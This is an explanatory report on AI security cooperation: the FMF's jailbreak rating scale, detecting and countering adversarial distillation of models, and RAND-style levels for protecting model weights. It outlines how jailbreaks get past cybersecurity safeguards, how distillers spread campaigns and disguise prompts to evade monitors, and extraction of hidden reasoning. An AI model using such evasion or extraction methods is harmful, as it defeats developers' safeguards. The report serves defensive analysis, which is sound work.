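The distinction matters because, the FMF argues, companies would send their peers fewer warnings if each warning automatically triggered a duty to report to a regulator. This seems right, particularly for near misses. If an employee receives a suspicious email and deletes it, there is no incident to report, but sharing the email could help other companies recognise the same attacker.

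The FMF also recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly and give companies enough time for a thorough analysis. There are good arguments for both. For example, a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But both would also reduce the burden on the companies that fund the FMF. A regulator might reasonably prefer a quick, incomplete report to a careful one that arrives after the attacker has moved on to another developer. Letting companies correct their initial reports would make it easier to address the FMF's concern about premature reporting.

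### A common scale for jailbreaks

The FMF also writes standards that any developer can use. One is its Jailbreak Rating Framework, now in version 1.0, which rates how dangerous a jailbreak is. It applies only to jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws.

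The rating combines four scores, each from 0 to 3. Two measure how much harm the jailbreak could do, and two measure how likely people are to find and use it.

| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that other models or tools don't already offer | The model is about as useful for attacks as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
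| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

A jailbreak posted on a public forum might fully unlock a model's hacking ability, but only for one target and only with an expert steering it. It would score 3, 0, 0 and 3, which add up to 6 out of 12. The framework turns the combined score into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain counts for more than the other three scores because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating, however famous and easy to use it is. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone flood a website with traffic, a service that criminals can already buy.

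Because the FMF measures the gain against whatever is available at the time, the same jailbreak may get a lower score in 2028 than in 2026. That is sensible, but it means each rating needs a date and someone has to judge what the black market currently offers. Two companies could easily disagree about that, and a developer rating a jailbreak of its own model would have some reason to choose the lower score.

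Anthropic had published an early draft of a very similar scheme in July 2026, after an incident that made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. It said it had worked on the draft with partners in its Glasswing project. According to SecurityBrief UK, the draft adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, which closely match the FMF's four. Tom's Hardware suspects that Anthropic contributed to the FMF version but found no confirmation. It wouldn't be surprising for a standard to start from one member's draft, and other companies can now object to the details. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

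The framework doesn't rate theft. A prompt that makes a model print its hidden reasoning could be very useful to someone trying to copy the model, but it wouldn't by itself help anyone attack a network, so it would presumably score 0 for capability gain. The FMF says a 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and it expects companies to handle such cases under their ordinary policies. Developers could use a similar scale for extraction methods, scoring how much of the reasoning a method recovers and how many companies' models it works on. A company that received a warning would then know how quickly it had to act.

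### What outsiders can check

The FMF's publications, including its advice on securing model weights, are open to anyone, and so are some of the facts behind them. For example, the FMF's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that every member has published a frontier AI framework, a document setting out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The FMF also says these frameworks treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk, which readers can check by looking up all six.

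The FMF's tax returns are also public. Figures from an early one, apparently for 2023, appear on Siviq. The FMF spent about $165,000 on advertising that year and was owed $500,000 at the end of it. The returns show roughly how big the organisation is and what it spends money on, but not how well its members cooperate.

The conditions of membership are much harder to check. A company has to provide evidence that its safety reviews can delay a release, but it provides that evidence to the FMF, whose board is made up of members' representatives. Outsiders can't read the March 2025 agreement or find out whether it sets any penalty for misusing a rival's information. They also can't tell whether all six members contribute information or some only receive it.

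Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the FMF published the network addresses its members had exchanged, attackers would switch to new ones, and a public collection of working jailbreaks would help them. But the FMF could publish yearly statistics that would reveal very little to attackers, such as how many warnings its members sent, how many led another company to close an account or fix a flaw, and how long that usually took.

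## What can companies detect by pooling information that each would miss alone?

A developer has to notice a distiller among its own customers before it can warn its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief published on the day of Anthropic's February accusations, describes five ways to use a stronger model to train another, from collecting its worked solutions to having it explain how it grades answers. People also do all five for ordinary reasons, which the FMF says makes detection a significant technical challenge.

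### Telling a distiller from a heavy customer

A developer can start by checking whether an account's usage looks normal. A new business customer usually tests a model, builds something with it and then gradually sends more requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, accounts that use far more than their subscription price would suggest, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

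Companies can then look for links between accounts. Anthropic noticed that accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. It interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts so that none gets overloaded or stands out. The requests themselves can also be evidence, especially when they are repetitive and focus on a few skills that are valuable for training.

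None of this proves that a customer is distilling. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how much a provider can learn from the requests alone. Khilar, an independent researcher, took real chatbot conversations from a public collection and added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts each, with every account sending a typical user's volume of requests. Methods that judged accounts one at a time caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught campaigns built from public sets of problems in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

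However, one version of the monitor also raised the alarm in 79–80% of weeks when a group of 3 or 10 accounts was running a standard mathematics test, as a company might do before choosing a model. The simulated distillers made up at least 14% of the accounts in each sample. When their share was 2.5% or less, which is surely more realistic for a service with millions of users, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable.

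The results were much better when the monitor started with some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of them, it found 96–100% of the whole campaign, although Khilar set the thresholds using knowledge that a real provider wouldn't have. A second paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), also uses known accounts to find others, but does so through timing. When a distiller's software shares work among many accounts, they tend to take turns, with one starting up a moment after another goes quiet. Starting from 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method needed 20 minutes of traffic to rank the others. For several common kinds of software, it ranked a campaign account above an unrelated one in 92–100% of comparisons. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern, so someone still has to find out what the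 accounts are for.

These experiments suggest that a tip from a rival could be very useful even if it leads to only a few accounts. If OpenAI shares the details of a payment card it has seen in a campaign and Anthropic finds the card on three of its own accounts, Anthropic can use those three to look for the campaign's other accounts.

### Why spreading a campaign weakens the evidence

Suppose three providers each investigate any group of accounts that sends 10,000 near-identical requests in a day. A distiller can send 8,000 to each provider, and none will investigate. If the providers compared their counts, they would see a total of 24,000, well over the threshold.

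A campaign can be split in this way even if it copies only one model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of someone who uses GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at the same time. Each company sees only part of the campaign. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, and Anthropic may see few or none of them. Amazon also promises customers not to share their requests or the model's answers with the model's developer.

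Aggregators such as OpenRouter routinely spread requests over several providers and can hide the customer's identity from them. CNAS points out that the aggregator has records that would identify the customer but no obligation to share them. A distiller can also run similar software on its own machines, and then no outside company has those records.

The American agencies say the Chinese companies deliberately spread out their operations to avoid detection at any single point. Working out who is responsible may also take information from more than one provider. One may know which card paid for an account, while another knows which office the requests came from. The three big cloud companies are all FMF members, so the FMF could in principle combine much of this information, if the companies' promises to customers allow it.

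### Four kinds of data to share

CNAS proposes that American developers, cloud companies and aggregators exchange account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. These differ considerably in how long they stay useful and what they reveal about customers.

Account indicators include email addresses, payment cards and billing addresses. A match is fairly strong evidence that accounts at two companies have the same owner, or at least the same supplier, because few strangers share a card. An email address probably stops being useful within hours or days, since resellers expect bans and keep replacements ready. A card or a registered company is harder to replace. Account indicators are also the most sensitive kind of data because they identify people, including some who did nothing wrong, such as the victim whose stolen card a reseller used to open an account. CNAS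 would withhold legal protection from any sharing of legitimate users' personal information, but a company often can't tell who is legitimate until it has investigated.

Network origins are the internet addresses that requests come from. They can show that a supposed customer in Ohio is using a rented server in Singapore. They become outdated quickly, and CNAS says resellers replace blocked machines faster than anyone can update a blacklist, so companies would have to exchange addresses automatically within minutes. The privacy risk is moderate. Some resellers send their traffic through ordinary home connections, and the servers they rent also carry the traffic of honest businesses, so a company that blocks a shared address may cut off people who have no connection to the distiller.

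Behavioural patterns, such as the timing of requests or a sudden move to a newly released model, should last longer because a distiller has to change its software or habits to remove them. Khilar found that one way to escape the timing test did not slow the distiller when a provider's usage limits were loose, but cut it to 55–61% of its normal speed when the limits were tight and it could run few requests at once. Companies can also describe a pattern without naming any customer. But a pattern fits many innocent users, so it is better for choosing which accounts to investigate than which to ban.

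Sharing hashes of customers' prompts would let companies compare the prompts without showing them to each other. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can practically recover the text from the string. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that each can find and remove copies.

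A standard hash matches only identical text. If one distiller's request ends with a full stop and another's doesn't, the two hashes will look unrelated. Hash functions are designed this way because if similar texts had similar hashes, a snooper could guess at a secret text and tell whether the guess was close. But this is a serious weakness for companies trying to match similar prompts. Anthropic saw variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, and each variation would have had its own hash.

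CNAS writes of "similar or matching hashes", which would require a different kind of fingerprint, one that stays roughly the same when the wording changes slightly. Companies could also remove the variable part of a prompt and hash only the fixed instructions. Either method would catch more distillers, but a fingerprint that tolerates small changes discloses more about what customers write. Even a standard hash doesn't fully protect a short or common prompt, because anyone can hash a list of likely prompts and look for matches. A standard hash may also stop being useful within seconds, since the distiller only has to reword the instructions.

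### What a second signal is worth

Every kind of data also fits some innocent customers, so its value depends on how many of them it wrongly flags. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are distilling. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts would flag 90 distillers and 999 innocent customers. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be distilling, because innocent customers are so numerous that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

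Suppose a rival now shares an indicator, such as a list of payment details from a campaign, that matches half of all distillers but only 1% of innocent accounts. If the two signals are independent, the indicator matches 45 of the 90 distillers that the detector flagged and about 10 of the 999 innocent accounts it flagged. An account with both signals therefore has about an 82% chance (45 in 55) of belonging to a distiller.

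Bayes' rule gives the same result. Before any evidence, the odds that an account is distilling are 1 to 999. The detector is 90 times more likely to flag a distiller than an innocent account (90% against 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. The indicator multiplies them by a further 50, which makes 4,500 to 999, or about 82%. The indicator would have been weak on its own, because it matches 50 distillers and 999 innocent accounts, so fewer than 5% of its matches are distillers.

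The second multiplication is valid only if innocent accounts that the detector has flagged are no more likely than other innocent accounts to match the indicator, and often they are more likely. For example, the indicator might be a set of hashed prompts, and many of the wrongly flagged accounts might belong to companies comparing Claude, GPT and Gemini. These companies send the same test questions to all three, so the detector flags them for repetition and the hashes match. If 20% of the wrongly flagged accounts match rather than 1%, about 200 innocent accounts have both signals, and the chance that an account with both is guilty falls to 18%.

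| Accounts | Distilling | Innocent | Share distilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Flagged and matching, signals independent | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Flagged and matching, signals overlap | 45 | 200 | 18% |

In the worst case, the rival's detector reacts to the same behaviour, so both companies flag the same accounts. The rival's warning then adds no information, and the figure stays at 8%. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a payment card and a pattern of requests, helps, but these can also have a common cause. A programmer who buys cheap access to Claude from a reseller may share cards and network addresses with distillers who use the same reseller.

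A more accurate detector would get more of its flags right without a rival's help. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic has claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its latest safeguards against distillation. At exactly 0.1%, the detector in the example would flag about 100 innocent accounts and 90 guilty ones, so 47% of its flags would be right. It is unclear whether Anthropic's figure refers to accounts or to single requests. If it refers to requests, an innocent customer who sends many of them could still trigger the safeguards fairly often.

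### What the companies actually exchange

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, but didn't mention the FMF. On 6 April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation. The full article, which Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relies mostly on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. Those sources said the sharing was still limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

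The FMF's director gave a more cautious account two months later. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, his written statement to a House subcommittee on 4 June, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies could share with each other, adding in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes blunter remarks that aren't in the written statement, presumably from his answers to questions. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

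Just Security concludes that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. That seems to contradict Bloomberg, but both could be right if the companies exchange facts and then act separately. For example, Anthropic can send OpenAI a suspicious network address, and OpenAI can decide for itself whether to close the accounts that use it. Acting together might mean agreeing to refuse the same customers or to limit access to new models at the same time, which carries more legal risk. The three companies may also share more with each other privately than all six members share through the FMF.

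Bloomberg's article describes a joint effort to keep unauthorised users from succeeding, but Meserole said that members had been careful even about discussing detection. Most likely, a few companies exchange some indicators after their lawyers have approved it, but have no common plan. Nobody has published how many indicators they exchange or how quickly.

There is little sign of a closer arrangement since then. In September the American agencies were still advising companies to set up intelligence sharing across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. That month Anthropic wrote in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it hoped its findings would help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Publishing a report is a legally safer way to warn rivals, but it is slow, and distillers can read the report too. In October Anthropic again called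 for developers and cloud platforms to work together, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Neither the FMF nor its members appear to have announced a shared database of the kind CNAS proposes.

Such a database could also help against threats other than distillation. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner favoured measures with this wider use, and gave shared threat intelligence as an example. She warned that some defences aimed at distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from other important threats (Toner, 2026).

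### What pooled data would still miss

A distiller that loses access to one provider can move to another. Anthropic said on 12 October that its new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extracted from Claude by 90–99%. As KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out, Anthropic measured this on its own platform, so the fall doesn't show that the distillers gave up. Companies could compare their figures for the same weeks to find out whether the distillers had moved, which none of them can do alone.

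Resellers are a harder problem because they can disguise most of the evidence that companies would share. Purchased accounts hide the customer's identity, rented servers hide where the requests come from, and requests from ordinary users make the pattern of behaviour harder to see. According to CNAS, only the prompts remain visible. One Chinese reseller, CloseAI, openly lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Pooling could raise that cost, since a payment card that Anthropic reported would also become useless at OpenAI and Google, but a reseller with enough customers can pass the expense on to them.

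If a reseller forwards real users' requests and saves the answers, the prompts may not reveal it either. Khilar points out that such requests can be statistically the same as those of any other users, in which case no monitor that looks only at prompts can separate them. Timing can still show that accounts are linked, but not whether anyone is keeping the answers to train a model. In the logs of a real AI service, Khilar found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that seemed to be relaying requests in rotation.

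The hardest case is a company that buys recorded conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks easier to stop than this trade. The buyer never contacts the developers, so they have none of its activity to compare. They can try to find the reseller that made the recordings, but by then the conversations may already have been sold several times.

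### Making the answers less useful to a copier

A developer can also try to make its model's answers worse training material. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, but the developer has to know whom to suspect. With the detector in the example above, 11 of every 12 accounts that got altered answers would belong to innocent customers, who might never find out why the model had become less useful. The agencies also report that distillers check the quality of the answers they collect to spot such countermeasures.

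Altering everyone's answers would avoid the need to identify distillers, but such defences have not done well in tests so far. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates nine defence set-ups on three benchmarks and finds that most offer limited protection against even the simplest attacker. Antidistillation sampling, one of the better-known methods, changes the model's choice of words so that a student model learns less from the text while a reader can still use it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether this method counts as effective depends on assumptions about how many requests the attacker can send, how much other data it has and how it uses the API. A defence that holds against an attacker with a small budget might therefore fail against a company that can send millions of requests.

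A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer puts into its model's wording. The developer later looks for traces of it in a suspected copy. This can provide evidence against the copier, but as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes, it doesn't prevent the distillation.

Anthropic has focused on protecting its models' hidden reasoning. According to KultureGeek, only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can reuse the reasoning it produced, and older Claude models with weaker protections can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also uses two classifiers to look for attempts to extract the reasoning. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive, though customers blocked by mistake may also have to pay. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic,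 and it attributes the 90–99% reduction to these measures. No outsider has audited that figure, which covers only the reasoning and not the answers customers see.

Detection can also reduce the benefit of distillation without catching anyone, because requests disguised to avoid it make poorer training material. Khilar trained a very small model on 3,000 questions and answers from each of several simulated campaigns, then tested it on school mathematics. Undisguised problems from a public set raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. Problems that a language model had rewritten to sound like ordinary users raised it by 4.4 points, and a selection of real users' prompts raised it by 2.2. No campaign that escaped every detector kept more than 42% of the benefit of the undisguised one. A larger model might lose less, and a distiller can partly compensate by sending more requests, although that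 costs more and gives the provider more activity to detect.

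## What would it take to keep model weights from being stolen?

Catching distillers doesn't protect a developer from someone who copies the weights. Most discussion of how to protect weights uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes how a thief might get the weights, which attackers could do it, and what would probably stop them. RAND interviewed 32 people for the paper, including government specialists and senior security staff at frontier developers.

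### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights. Many are familiar from other industries, such as using a stolen password, exploiting outdated software, or finding a forgotten copy on a badly protected server. Some involve no hacking, because an attacker can bribe an engineer, or train a spy and get them hired. Another needs only a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device when someone plugs it in. An attacker needs just one method to work, so excellent software security doesn't make up for a badly guarded data center.

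Few attackers can use every route. RAND divides them into five classes by their resources. It asked experts how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed against an average technology company with basic security, where success means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. For bribery, the experts estimated a chance of at most 20% for an amateur, 60–80% for a criminal syndicate, and over 80% for the most capable states. For placing a spy among job applicants, they estimated at most 20% for the syndicate and 40–60% for a leading intelligence agency's standard operation. The figures are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states, whose operations mostly stay secret.

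Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Login with a second factor; a record of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys; tests by an outside team |
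| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through restricted software; two people to approve sensitive code; background checks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; separate machines for the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, or special tamper-proof hardware; armed guards; nobody alone with the system |

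A developer that meets one of RAND's security levels could still have its weights stolen. RAND adds a defence against a particular attack at the level where its experts put the attacker's chance of success above 20%. A level may therefore include no defence against an attack with a 10% chance of success, although ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

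RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Outsiders are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because a state that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it.

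### Fewer people, fewer programs

The simplest way to make theft harder is to give fewer people access to the weights. In RAND's example for SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought cutting that far was unnecessary or impossible. These limits also protect against outsiders, since an intruder who takes over an employee's computer can do only what that employee could.

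Programs' access to the weights needs limits as well. A small tool that looks up one number in the file by its position can copy the entire model if someone runs it enough times. RAND therefore recommends hardened interfaces, which offer a few functions that the security team has checked for this kind of misuse. A customer's interface might accept and return only text, while researchers who train the model further would get one with slightly more functions. But much of the software people use for debugging, and for studying how models work internally, gives full access to the weights. A developer at SL3 would have to rewrite it or confine it to an isolated room.

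At SL3, two people must also approve any change to sensitive code. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over two employees' machines could propose a change from one at night and approve it from the other before either employee woke up. The wait also slows legitimate work. Five corrections to that code, each depending on the last, would take at least five days instead of perhaps an afternoon.

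### Decrypting the weights only inside the chip

A developer can easily encrypt weights on a disk, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them, and someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing moves the decryption into protected hardware.

In outline, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that identifies it. When the chip starts up, it takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key that the rest of the computer can't read. The developer's systems check the signature, a step called attestation, and send the encrypted weights only if the chip is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the host computer can't reach, runs the model, and releases only the model's answer.

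RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. It still has gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. An attacker who compromises that processor may defeat both protections. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist, so customers are responsible for defending against a thief who can work on the chip in a laboratory.

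As with the tool that looks up one number at a time, an attacker may be able to combine operations that the chip allows individually into a sequence that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's own low-level software verify the sequence of tasks and doesn't rely on the main processor. Alternatively, a developer can merge many small operations into a few large programs and check that no combination of them leaks anything. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it complicates the developer's software.

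### Suppliers and sealed rooms

An attacker who can alter a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security measure. For critical hardware, Thiergart and colleagues call for inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Software from outside suppliers also poses a risk. RAND thinks the popular machine-learning packages would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so many outside components. The developer would have to put great effort into securing these packages or write its own.

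Physical isolation removes the network path that most thieves would use. At SL5, the weights stay on machines with no outside connection, except for copies in special tamper-proof devices. The machines sit in rooms like those where American agencies handle their most secret intelligence. The walls block radio signals because a nearby receiver can sometimes decode the faint emissions from computers. Phones stay outside, and staff inspect the equipment as often as weekly for drill holes and swapped cables. Isolation still isn't complete, since people have to carry some data in and out, and RAND includes attacks on disconnected networks among its 38 routes.

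### How long does it take to smuggle out a terabyte?

Limiting the rate of outgoing data helps even when every other defense has failed and a thief is inside the network. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, or a million megabytes, and the only connection out of the building carries one megabyte a second, sending them out takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A developer can enforce the limit in hardware, for example with a cable that can't carry more, so that even an intruder who controls every computer inside can't exceed it.

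However, the thief doesn't need the whole terabyte. If the file stores each weight in 16 bits, a copy rounded to 4 bits takes up a quarter of the space and may still perform decently. Transferring that copy out would take 2.9 days. Many large models also consist of separate parts, only a few of which are used for any given word, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. Transferring a quarter of the 4-bit copy would take 17 hours. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

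Legitimate traffic can slow a theft or speed it up. If answers to users fill 90% of the connection and the thief has to hide in the rest, the theft takes ten times as long. But the developer has to set the limit above what its users need. If they need 10 megabytes a second and the limit is 11, the thief can hide in the spare megabyte a second and again take the 4-bit copy in 2.9 days. A thief who cut off the users and took the whole connection would need a little over six hours, although the outage would presumably set off an alarm.

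RAND's example for SL4 is far stricter. All the network connections together may carry no more data per year than 5% of the size of the weights, which is 50 gigabytes for this model.

| Speed available to the thief | Full file (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days | 17 hours |
| 0.1 megabytes per second | 116 days | 29 days | 7 days |
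| 50 gigabytes per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

A limit of fifty gigabytes a year allows about 1.6 kilobytes, or fewer than 300 words, a second. That is enough for about 60 people who read the model's answers all day, but far too little for a public service with millions of customers. Compressing the text would only roughly triple the capacity. RAND says that more research is needed to set the threshold, and its experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. Judging by these figures, a strict limit suits a model that a small team uses for research much better than one the company sells.

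The limit also has to apply to the combined total across all researchers and data centers. RAND suggests that 50 approved researchers at SL3 might each be allowed to take out one gigabyte a month. A single rogue researcher would need about 21 years to remove the 4-bit copy, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. Similarly, if a developer keeps copies in ten data centers, each with its own limit, a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each.

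A slow leak gives the developer time to notice it. If nobody is monitoring for leaks, five months is long enough for a thief to copy the model, although the developer may have released a better one by then.

### Can anyone reach the highest level?

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the task force's draft standard, thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind CISO for their contributions, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. So competitors are already helping to write a common security standard outside the Frontier Model Forum. Chip providers and data center operators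 also take part, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

One proposed design is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts, years ahead of publicly known methods, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for an isolated network that may span several sites. Within it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave is in a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Only tested and signed code runs there, so researchers can't write and try out code on the spot. Research experiments designed by an AI model run in the outer network, away from the weights.

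This design cannot serve customers, because nothing on the network is open to the public. Thiergart and colleagues intend it mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that wanted to sell access to the same model would need something else. RAND suggested a tamper-proof device that stores the weights and can run the model but cannot output the weights, though it knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities*, for which more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's tasks, still lists a secure module of this kind as something to build. It ranks eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranks fourth.

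Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help. They also want developers to quarantine all outside data and screen it for hidden attacks on their models before using it, but say that existing detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that breakthroughs are needed. This is a problem for developers because they train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet.

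Training one model across several sites is another open problem. The data centers normally exchange huge updates constantly, which the limits on the enclaves would prevent. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft mentions, as a speculative example, a form of training in which the sites would synchronise once a day. Developers may have to train each protected model at a single site, and some may not have one large enough.

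How long this would take is uncertain. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, one of the task force's leaders said the aim was three years, ideally less. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that it could take five years of research and development, while Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to get there faster. Developers would apparently start from around SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Finishing by 2028 looks optimistic, because new security features in chips take years to develop, suitable buildings take time to construct, and the standard still depends on breakthroughs in detecting malicious data.

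A more limited version may be feasible much sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running finished models and says engineers could build it today with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. The operator would have to accept fixed software, little connectivity and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be far less useful to a developer that changes its model every week.

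Slower research is probably the main drawback of SL5. Good estimates of the slowdown are hard to find, but many of the measures would delay people's work directly. Engineers couldn't test a quick idea on the weights. They would work without phones or video calls, in rooms that nobody may enter alone, and most visitors would need an escort with the highest level of clearance. RAND's version of SL5 would forbid them to plug in an outside device, even to repair a broken system. Developers could avoid some of the delay, for instance by testing ideas on smaller models outside the enclave, or by having the protected model write a plan and a weaker model carry it out. But a developer that accepted the remaining delay on its own would still fall behind less careful competitors.

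A developer that protects its weights could still lose its methods, which, unlike the weights, are spread across source code, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes five levels of protection that mirror those for weights. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a technique. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an engineer from taking what they know to a rival or a foreign government. RAND says the measures at the lower levels are close to what most frontier developers "might already be implementing".

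### Which measures can rivals share?

Cooperation helps most where every company would otherwise have to invent, buy or test the same thing, as with chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers have to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because they can't influence the design afterwards. A manufacturer is more likely to add memory isolation or physical protection if several large customers ask for the same version. Joint requests matter even more for a tamper-proof weight module, because few companies would ever buy one.

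Designs for hardened interfaces, enclaves and secure buildings are also worth sharing. Customers don't choose a model by how its developer stores the weights, so a developer gives up little by publishing a sound design, and rivals may find mistakes in it. Companies could also share research on output limits, especially on how small a stolen copy can get before it stops being useful. Each company would still have to choose its own limit, since models differ in size and number of users.

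Developers duplicate a lot of each other's work when they check suppliers. If one company X-rays a batch of network cards and finds that someone has altered them, the others will want to know before they install cards from that batch. Sharing test results can be just as valuable, because when a hired team of attackers gets weights out through a widely used piece of software, every developer that runs it has the same weakness. *AI Security Priorities* ranks common specifications for such attack tests as the second most cost-effective task in the field. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells these tests, and they disclose that the recommendation could expand its market. The recommendation is still sensible, because without a common specification a company can't tell whether a rival's clean result came from strong defences or a weak test.

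Sharing too much is risky. If all developers buy the same encryption device, a single flaw in it exposes them all. Thiergart and colleagues address this within one company by placing two devices from different suppliers in series on every line between sites, but that does little for the industry if every company picks the same two. Detailed security plans also help thieves. RAND's SL4 measures include keeping the details of a company's weight protection secret, so companies can safely compare the types of protection they use but not their detailed plans.

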